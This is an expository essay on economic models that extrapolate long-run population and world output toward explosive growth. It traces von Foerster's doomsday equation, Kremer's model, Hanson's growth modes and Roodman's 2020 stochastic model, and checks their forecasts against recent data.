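# Extrapolating long-run economic growth to explosive growth: Kremer, Hanson, Roodman and their critics

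## 1960 to 1993: why a larger population was expected to grow faster

Extrapolations of long-run growth fit a curve to estimates of human population or production over thousands of years, then extend the curve into the future. The usual measure of production is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for inflation. Over the long run, GWP has grown faster as it has become larger. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. The simplest curve that captures this acceleration reaches infinity a few decades from now.

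The researchers who first drew attention to the problem, in 1960, were studying population. For most of the record, output and population grew at about the same rate because income per person changed little.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate is constant, so that every doubling takes the same time. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises. One equation covers exponential growth and the kind of superexponential growth that matters most here:

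dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, t is time and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives a percentage growth rate of s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every size and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with size and growth is called hyperbolic.

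Solving the equation from a starting size y₀ gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

For positive B, the bracket starts above zero and shrinks at a constant rate. It reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), and y becomes infinite at that time because the outer power is negative. Since the starting growth rate is s·y₀^B, this time equals 1/(B × the starting growth rate). For an economy that starts out growing at 2% a year, y becomes infinite after 50 years if B is 1 and after 100 years if B is 0.5.

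Doubling times show the same result without calculus. When B is 1, each doubling in size also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. A smaller B shortens each doubling by less, but the times still add up to a finite sum, so any B above zero leads to infinite size in a finite time. Other kinds of superexponential growth need not do this. Roodman points out that the curves in the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology can speed up forever without reaching infinity on any date.

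### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that a population's growth slows as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle fit that pattern well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people are different because they communicate, which lets them form coalitions and face nature almost as a single player. A larger human population might therefore grow faster than a small one, which corresponds to a positive B in the equation above.

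They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and fitted this curve by least squares:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent corresponds to a B of about 1.01, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026.

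The exact date was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the fitted date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Time magazine's report on the paper had already said that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the paper as an argument about control, in which something would have to keep the population within bounds. Von Foerster and his coauthors imagined a social thermostat, a "peoplo-stat", to do this.

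Still, the curve stayed close to the actual population for a surprisingly long time. James Serrin published "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in 1975, and Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, compares the formula with the actual totals and finds that it held until the 1990s. After that, its estimates were far too high. The formula implied a doubling time of about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, and it gives roughly 470 billion people for July 2026.

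The curve's thirty years of accuracy are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forecast of population size can continue to look accurate long after the process behind it has changed. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1963, at over 2% a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), so the acceleration had stopped within three years of the curve's publication. But the curve's growth rate for 1963 was only about 1.5%, and the real population was pulling ahead of it. The curve took three decades to catch up and overshoot.

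### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and his co-authors had a formula and a loose explanation based on cooperation. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), derived nearly the same formula from two economic assumptions.

His starting point is a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output. With the amount of land fixed and set equal to one,

Y = A·p^α

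Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is a number between zero and one. Because α is below one, each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person is Y/p, or A·p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows for a given A.

The first assumption is Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus: extra people absorb extra output, and income per person stays near subsistence. If income rises above a fixed level ȳ, the population grows until income is back at ȳ. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives the population that a given technology can support:

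p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

The second assumption concerns invention. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, then twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. Kremer therefore lets technology grow at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two assumptions together gives

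growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1 and s equal to g/(1−α). More people make more inventions, which feed more people.

One objection is that China and India were populous for centuries and poor in recent ones, while small rich countries lead in technology. Part of Kremer's answer is that inventions cross borders. Belgium is rich because it can use techniques from everywhere, so the relevant population is that of the whole connected world. He also considers the possibility that poor people invent less. Crowding would then add potential inventors but make each of them poorer, and with α at two thirds, total invention would fall only if a person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. In the long run this effect disappears, because under the Malthusian assumption income per person does not change as the population grows.

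A harder objection came from the economist Charles Jones. Perhaps new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, or researchers duplicate one another's work. Jones wrote the yearly addition to technology as g·p^ψ·A^φ. The number ψ measures how research output responds to the number of people, and φ how it responds to what they already know; the simple model has both equal to one. Substituting this into the Malthusian population equation gives hyperbolic growth again, with

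B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

If each invention adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, φ is zero and a given number of inventors produce ever smaller percentage gains. With ψ at one and α at two thirds, B is still two thirds, and the population still reaches infinity on a finite date. Diminishing returns to research are therefore not enough to stop the explosion while every gain in output turns into more people. If population instead grows at a steady rate n, regardless of output, the same research equation makes technology grow at the steady rate ψn/(1−φ). The two cases differ only in whether output feeds back into the number of researchers, which is also the central issue in the dispute over explosive growth.

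### What the population record shows

If the simple model is right, a plot of population growth against population should give a straight line through zero. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. The figures before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those up to 1900 mostly from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the later ones mainly from the United Nations.

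The slope was 0.524 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, with a standard error of 0.026 and an intercept indistinguishable from zero. The regression's R² of 0.92 somewhat overstates the fit, because the variation in growth rates is concentrated in the short, recent periods, when growth was fast. Growth averaged over ten years is also noisier than growth averaged over a thousand. When Kremer gave long periods more weight to correct for this, the slope fell only slightly, to 0.504, but R² fell to 0.62. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between about 0.5 and 0.8.

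Kremer also estimated the exponent B from the data instead of fixing it at 1. Using all periods, the estimate was 1.03 with the weighting and 1.43 without it. Leaving out the periods after 1970, when growth had begun to slow, gave 1.22 with the weighting and 0.907 without it. All four estimates are far from zero, the value for exponential growth. Kremer advised treating them with caution, since quite different exponents fitted almost equally well. Roodman later re-estimated the exponent with a different statistical method.

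Population figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are uncertain, but Kremer argued that random errors in the data would make his result look weaker than it is. If the estimate for some year is too low, that year enters the regression as a small population, and growth from that year to the next estimate looks faster than it was. Such errors pair small populations with fast growth, whereas Kremer found that larger populations grew faster, so the true slope should be steeper than the measured one.

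This is a good argument if the errors are independent, but it fails if the historians who made the estimates shared a picture of the past and filled the gaps to match. Kremer thought that any such picture in McEvedy and Jones was one of jumps followed by plateaus, which would not favor his theory. The researcher Ben Garfinkel later doubted that the ancient figures were reliable enough to be used this way at all.

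The table below checks the fit by comparing the population at several dates, multiplied by the slope of 0.524, with the growth that followed. It ignores the intercept. All rows but the last use Kremer's data. The last uses Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on the UN's 2024 projections, still the current edition on the UN Population Division's website.

| Date | Population (billions) | Growth implied by the slope (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
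|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| AD 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 0.425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| 2026 | 8.30 | 4.35 | 0.83 |

From 1500 to 1900, recorded growth is close to what the slope implies. In 5000 BC it is about thirteen times the implied rate, but the gap is only 0.03 percentage points, which barely affects the regression's fit. The high R² is therefore weak evidence that the rule held in deep prehistory. Kremer's figures give separate evidence that the upward trend is older than the industrial revolution. The population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

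The same slope also implies a date when the population would become infinite. With B equal to 1, the number of years until then is 1 divided by the growth rate. The 3.02 billion people of 1960 imply growth of 1.58% a year and an infinite population about 63 years later, in 2023. Starting from the 4.45 billion of 1980 also gives 2023. But starting from the 170 million of the year 1 gives a date around 1120, because the population then stagnated for centuries when its growth should have accelerated under the rule. The stagnation could reflect bad luck, such as epidemics and collapsing empires, or it could mean that the rule is only approximate. Either way, the agreement between modern starting points doesn't show how reliable the 2023 date is.

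By 1980 growth had fallen below the line, and by 2026 it was less than a fifth of what the line requires.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

World totals give only one history, in which population and technology rise together and either could be driving the other. Kremer therefore compared regions that had been largely isolated from one another since the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby, almost ending contact between them. If all five regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors from the start, and their technology should have advanced faster.

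In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact between the Old World and the Americas, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

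If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by technology as by area would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. This is suggestive, but it is only one ranking of a few cases. A large landmass also offers more climates and more species to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. The comparison does count against the idea that technology speeds up by itself at the same pace everywhere.

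Kremer then predicted population densities, which is a more demanding test. He assumed that every region started with the same density, about 0.03 people per square kilometre, and the same quality of land. He chose the value of g/(1−α) that produced the Old World's actual density of 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500. The model then implied almost no change in Tasmania and Australia over 11,500 years, which is roughly what happened. For the Americas, it implied 0.056 people per square kilometre. The estimate in his data is 0.36, more than six times as high, and other historians' estimates are higher still.

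Kremer also needed a value of g/(1−α) about six times the slope from his regressions. He suggested that the population figure for 10,000 BC might be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa, which had little contact across the desert, perhaps belonged in a separate category. With both changes, the implied density for the Americas rises to about 0.2. The evidence fits the ranking of the regions better than it fits the equation. Hyperbolic growth is so sensitive to its starting point that a modest error in the initial population becomes a large one later.

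### Why Kremer did not predict an explosion

The simple model assumes that population responds to income at once, but there is a limit to how many children people can raise. Kremer's fuller model includes this limit and makes population growth depend on income. Growth is zero at subsistence, rises as people can afford to feed more children, and peaks at some income y*. Above y* it falls, because birth rates drop as societies become richer (the demographic transition). They drop because parents' time becomes more valuable and education changes what parents want for their children.

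At first the population is small and technology advances slowly, so income only slightly above subsistence is enough for population growth to keep up. But a larger population makes technology advance faster, and population growth can then keep up only if income is higher. Income therefore rises, slowly for millennia. This feedback between population and technology eventually makes technology advance faster than population can grow at any income. More of each improvement then goes into living standards, income passes y*, and population growth declines, which weakens the feedback.

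Kremer expected population growth to slow as incomes rose and fertility fell, without famine or environmental collapse. At the time, his expectation rested more on theory than on statistics. Population growth had been slowing for thirty years, but a standard test on his weighted regression gave little evidence of a break in 1970. The evidence since then is much clearer, and the United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Kremer was right about the direction, though he was partly explaining a slowdown that had already begun.

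Kremer's model is less definite about income. If φ equals one, so that technology grows in proportion to the number of people, and population never stops growing, the growth rate of income per person rises without limit. Kremer could rule out values of φ above one, because they would have made technology accelerate far more in the twentieth century than it did, but a value of exactly one was harder to rule out. By matching the modern record to the ancient one, he arrived at a φ of two fifths and a ψ of six fifths. With those values and α at two thirds, income per person eventually grows at about 1.7 times the growth rate of population. If population grew at 1% a year, income per person would grow steadily at 1.7%, and if population stopped growing, income per person would eventually stop growing too.

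## 1998 to 2000: Hanson's three growth modes and his forecast of a fourth

In Kremer's equation, growth speeds up continuously as population rises. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth with jumps between them. His three modes are hunting, farming and industry. On this view, decades of steady growth are normal, and the question is whether another jump will follow.

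Hanson revised the paper several times up to December 2000. The fits, dates and doubling times below come from the May 2000 revision unless otherwise noted.

### De Long's estimates of world product

Kremer had measured population, but Hanson preferred to measure output because wealth had grown much faster than population for about a century. The economist Brad De Long had just produced a suitable series in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) by multiplying Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person.

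De Long took incomes after 1820 from the economic historian Angus Maddison and inferred earlier ones from population growth. Income and population growth had been closely correlated between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, with each extra percentage point of annual population growth associated with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long interpreted this relationship as Malthusian and applied it to earlier periods, so that slow population growth implied low income. His preferred series rises from $92 per person in one million BC to only $138 by 1500.

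DeLong also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied income growth since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Hanson used the adjusted series, in which world product grew 37-fold during the twentieth century, compared with 19-fold without the adjustment.

Hanson replaced De Long's earliest population figures, which were Deevey's forty-year-old speculations, with more recent estimates. Genetic evidence suggested about ten thousand people around two million BC, and another estimate gave about half a million around 750,000 BC. Of his resulting 54 data points, those before 1820 add almost no economic evidence to what Kremer already had, because De Long computed income per person from population and it hardly changes over that period. Any doubt about the ancient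 population figures therefore also applies to Hanson's modes.

### Two ways to combine the modes

Hanson's simpler fit treats world product as a sum of exponential terms, one for each growth mode. A term that starts tiny but grows fast makes no visible difference for a long time, but it eventually overtakes the others, and the whole economy then grows at its rate. Hanson needed four terms, with doubling times of 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. He reported an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

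That comparison favors the sum because it has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each term), while the hyperbola has at most three. Hanson also fitted the logarithm of world product, so the errors in world product itself must be larger than these percentages. For example, De Long's series is flat from year 1 to year 400, but an economy doubling every 860 years would have grown by more than a third over that period. Hanson attributed the main errors to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which his model leaves out.

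The 58-year term was a problem because it matched no obvious stage of history. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows. Hanson therefore tried a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

C(x,y,a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a controls how they combine. When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is simply the larger of the two, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new one. In between, the growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. A small a makes those weights shift slowly even when y is growing much faster than x, so the transition takes longer.

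Hanson also used the power *a* to judge whether two modes are substitutes, which compete to do the same job, or complements, which make each other more productive. He took a value above 1 as a sign of substitutes, because the combined output is then less than the sum of the parts, and a value below 1 as a sign of complements, because the combined output is then more than the sum.

With this form Hanson needed only three modes. Two powers, one for each transition, replaced the fourth term, so the model still had eight adjustable parameters. The average error was 1.7%. The table gives the results and includes, for comparison, an earlier mode that Hanson added from fossil evidence, the growth of animal brains.

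| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 65,000-fold (brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 160 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 240 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 150 times | over 580-fold by 2000 |

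The power was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which fits the fact that hunters and farmers competed for land and labor. It was 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson attributed the lower value to better farming releasing workers for industry and industrial technology improving farming.

A power as low as 0.094 makes the transition very slow. By the formula, industry's weight in the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, or 68 of industry's doubling times, whereas farming needed fewer than three of its own. This is why industry becomes dominant in the table only in 2020, twenty years after Hanson was writing, and why its doubling time is listed as 6.3 years when the actual economy was doubling about every 15. Hanson's forecast starts from the 6.3-year figure, an eventual doubling time that the world economy has never reached.

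Hanson looked for early signs of the industrial mode in things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the "industrial" mode is really about networks of specialists creating and spreading knowledge.

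### From past speed-ups to a forecast

If the next transition speeds up growth by about as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These figures come from dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each speed-up in the table. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of the forecast depends on the CES form. In the sum of four exponentials, the industrial revolution is two smaller steps, a 15-fold speed-up followed by a 4-fold one. The same method then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. So choosing between two curves that fit the past almost equally well can change the forecast doubling time from weeks to years. Hanson's original forecast, in the June 1998 mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had a similarly wide range. He expected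 a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

For the arrival date, he asked how long industry would last if it produced as much growth as an earlier mode had.

| Fit and measure of growth | Dates from the economic modes | Date from animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, growth of world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth of world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
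| CES, doublings of the dominant mode's own term | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed when Hanson published them. He explained the two from the CES fit by noting that industry had already multiplied world product more than hunting or farming did, even though by his dating industry had not fully arrived. The last row instead counts doublings of the farming term alone, which doubled about 7.6 times between 4856 BC and 2020. Adding 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years to 2020 gives 2067. This change of count moves the forecast by eighty or ninety years, and nothing in the data favors one count over the other.

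Hanson also checked what his models would have forecast in 1900 from the data up to then. The sum of exponentials gave a 35-fold increase in world product by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, gave only a 22-fold increase. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but it placed the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than transition dates.

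In Hanson's example of a transition, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

Between May and December 2000, Hanson made his forecast of the new mode's speed bolder but became more cautious about whether the change would happen. In the May abstract he wrote of a doubling time "measured in weeks, not years", and in the closing summary he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. In the December abstract he wrote of "days, not years", but also that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The later summary, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, has "could see" and a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less".

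Hanson suggested that computers that replace most human labor could cause the fourth growth mode. Computer hardware performance had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and some forecasters expected a desktop machine to match the raw computing power of a human brain in the mid-2020s. His formal model of such an economy gave doubling times of about a year, or even much less. He mentioned mature nanotechnology as a route to still faster growth.

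Hanson has since repeated the forecast on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *Flexible Law Wins* he wrote that, judging by the number of doublings, the world is "already overdue" for a transition. In *Testing My Growth Model* he expected a transition within a century or so that would take less than five years and lead to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

### How much the past transitions can show

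The forecast of one to two and a half weeks rests on three speed-ups. One of them compares human economies with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson admitted is not obviously growth in world product. The other two are similar in size, but that is not much evidence that the next will be similar, especially when the size of one depends on how the modeller divides up the industrial revolution. Karnofsky sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, though he still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

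The years since 2000 offer a partial test of the CES fit. With Hanson's parameters, the formula gives growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, enough to double world product in about 13 years. By Roodman's figures, the doubling took 19 years. De Long's adjustment for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, explains some of the gap, but even with it the doubling would have taken about 16 years. The economy has therefore not moved toward the 6.3-year doubling time as the fit implied it would. A longer industrial doubling time would lengthen the next one in proportion, but only to perhaps a month if the industrial economy doubles every 15 years and the next speed-up is about 150-fold. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that another speed-up of this size will happen at all.

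Hanson's fitted curves do not show what would make growth speed up again. Kremer's model does, because it contains a mechanism in which more people make more inventions. Hanson suggested that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, but his equations contain no such threshold. Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials implies that the processes behind every later revolution were already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, only too small to notice. Going back in time, the farming term in Hanson's sum falls below the output of a single person around 23,000 BC, then halves some 2,300 more times before reaching the start of the series. If each term is instead treated as real only from the time it became large enough to matter, the curve summarises when the transitions happened but does not explain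 their timing or give any grounds for dating the next one.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* later defended separate jumps on historical grounds. But Roodman points out that if ever-faster modes continued without end, output would reach infinity on a finite date, as it would on a single accelerating curve. Each mode would last a similar number of doublings, but each doubling would take less than a hundredth as long as in the mode before, so the total time would be finite.

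Hanson's own table implies a scale effect. World product doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the change to farming, which gives a B of about 0.9. The change from farming to industry gives about 0.95. Both are close to the value of 1 in Kremer's simple model, so Hanson's modes roughly follow a hyperbola in discrete steps. He thought it quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes, and asked only whether a world that had already seen several might see one more. Even a slow new mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years, and he expected growth to run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

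## 2020: Roodman's model of world output and the dispute over the historical data

Kremer fitted one accelerating curve to the past and Hanson fitted a series of jumps, but neither worked out how far chance events could push the economy off its path. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up that problem in 2020. He wanted a base rate, a measure of how much growth rates had changed in the past as output rose.

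The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts improve when people check the details of a case (the inside view) against the record of similar cases (the outside view). The inside view of this century was that growth would slow to 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is falling and poor countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman built an outside view from gross world product since 10,000 BC. He thought the disagreement between the two views might be useful, though he didn't expect his to replace the inside view.

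### Adding randomness at every instant

Kremer's least-squares regressions treat growth over each period as a function of the population at the start, plus a random error. Kremer applied this formula to periods ranging from a decade to hundreds of thousands of years, but Roodman objects that no single process could produce data that fit it at every length. Suppose the formula holds for every five-year period. A plague in the first five years leaves fewer people, which also lowers growth in the next five. The error over ten years therefore depends on the growth curve itself, so the same formula can't hold for ten-year periods. The method also understates extreme outcomes, because early good luck compounds when growth is accelerating.

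Roodman's solution was to let chance act at every instant:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a tiny interval dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) is reinvestment, the part of output that goes into raising future output, and B is the scale effect as before. When δ is negative, the term δ·Y is depreciation, as tools wear out and people forget techniques. In the last term, dW is a fresh random step at each instant, and σ scales the shocks. The square root is the geometric mean of Y and Y^(1+B), so the size of a shock depends on the quantities that drive both depreciation and reinvestment.

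Roodman chose this random term partly for convenience. On a plain hyperbola, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line, and output becomes infinite when Y^(−B) reaches zero. With this random term, Y^(−B) follows a process that financial economists already used to model interest rates, and its probabilities have exact formulas. But B then controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, so the fit may misjudge how random history has been.

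To compare the two methods, Roodman simulated histories from his own equation and used both methods to estimate B from each. His method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for least squares. As he acknowledges, his method was bound to do well on data from his own equation, but the test shows how much the choice of method can affect precision.

### The estimates

Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. The early population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, as Kremer's did, and the incomes mostly from Maddison. Roodman rejected De Long's method of inferring ancient incomes from population growth, which implied that income rose substantially between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall. He also left out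 De Long's adjustment for new goods, because products improved before 1800 too and he had no way to measure by how much.

Roodman's preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is about half of Kremer's value but still far from zero. When the model starts from GWP in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The table shows how the result changes with the data.

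| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from one million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from one million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

The choice between yearly and ten-yearly data moves the date by about two decades. Roodman mildly preferred ten-yearly data because yearly figures include short-lived booms and slumps, which lower the estimate of B. He left out the figures before 10,000 BC because they are especially conjectural and because ideas probably spread very differently before people had language. Fitting the model to population gives a much later date because falling birth rates had already slowed population growth.

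The timing of a takeoff depends heavily on the model's randomness. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC. One explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000.

But in the model, randomness barely affects whether an explosion eventually happens. Starting from 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. It is so small because output can avoid exploding only by falling so low that depreciation outweighs reinvestment. In the preferred fit, that happens below about $69 million a year, so world output would have to shrink roughly a millionfold. Because the equation has no term for falling birth rates, scarce resources or research that stops producing gains, the probability is almost no guide to whether an explosion will really happen.

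With a B of 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before. GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. The next doubling would then take 13 years and the one after that 9. All future doublings, including these two, would take about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060.

That is 13 years later than Roodman's median date because his model starts from the level of output and does not account for its recent growth rate. On a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the doubling that ended in 2019 would have taken 13 years, but it took 19, so the world was already growing more slowly than the curve implied when the forecast began.

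### How the model fails its own tests

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and then predicting GWP at that date. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions, and one high percentile would not make the next likely to be high too. The 1820 figure was at the 95th percentile, and those for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier surge. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. When the model is fitted to the whole series, the percentiles fall steadily from 1960 on.

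These runs suggest that random variation around a smooth curve does not fully explain the fast growth of the nineteenth century or the slower growth since 1960. Adding recent data also delays the forecast explosion. The median explosion year was 2031 when Roodman stopped his series at 2000, and 2047 when he included data through 2019. With De Long's series, also stopped at 2000, it was 2022.

Growth since 2019 has continued to be low compared with the model's median path. On that path, output would rise by about two thirds between 2019 and 2026, and annual growth would reach 8% to 9% by 2026. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output fell by about 3% in 2020, rose by more than 6% in 2021 and has since grown by 3% to 4% in most years. If growth in 2026 is about 3%, output will have risen by a little over a fifth since 2019. The pandemic explains little of the gap, since even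 seven years of growth at 3.5% would have added only 27%.

This outcome alone doesn't refute the model. A rough calculation from the fitted parameters puts it at about the 15th percentile of the forecasts for 2026. But it follows several other low values, and the model's parameters stay the same unless someone fits it again. If the model is restarted from the lower 2026 level with those parameters, the median explosion year moves only to about 2051, and predicted growth for 2027 is again around 7%.

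### Why Roodman still took the forecast seriously

Roodman didn't believe that output could become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the energy reaching the economy from the sun and the earth's interior is limited. But he thought dismissing the acceleration for that reason would be a mistake, since standard economics explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth.

He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. In the next generation there is four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6. Output then reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase after the previous generation's fourfold increase.

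Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, which economists still teach, lets labor and technology grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output. Those rates hold the whole economy to steady growth, so Solow in effect assumed steady growth instead of explaining it. When Roodman let output affect every input, the inputs almost always exploded or decayed instead of settling at a constant positive growth rate.

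As in Jones's version of Kremer's model, diminishing returns to research need not remove this instability. In Roodman's model, φ measures how the level of technology affects the return on further research spending, and negative values mean that ideas get harder to find. His example economy still tends to explode for any φ above −9, and he estimates from US data since 1930 that φ is about −3. This φ is not directly comparable with the one in Jones's equation, which applies to the number of researchers rather than to research spending.

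An unstable economy can also collapse. When Roodman added slowly renewing natural resources that production uses up to his model, the simulated economy took off, exhausted the resources and fell to almost nothing. He hoped this was unrealistic, partly because his simulated people never change their behavior as resources run out. But the simulation showed that a model can reproduce the past acceleration without predicting endless growth. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that either a boom or a collapse is possible. He considered AI the most plausible cause of a boom.

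Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, came to give the forecast less weight while working on his own report on explosive growth, published in 2021. He pointed out that Jones's research equation explains steady growth if the number of researchers grows exponentially. Roodman had objected that US population growth fell fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. But the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, as more people go into research.

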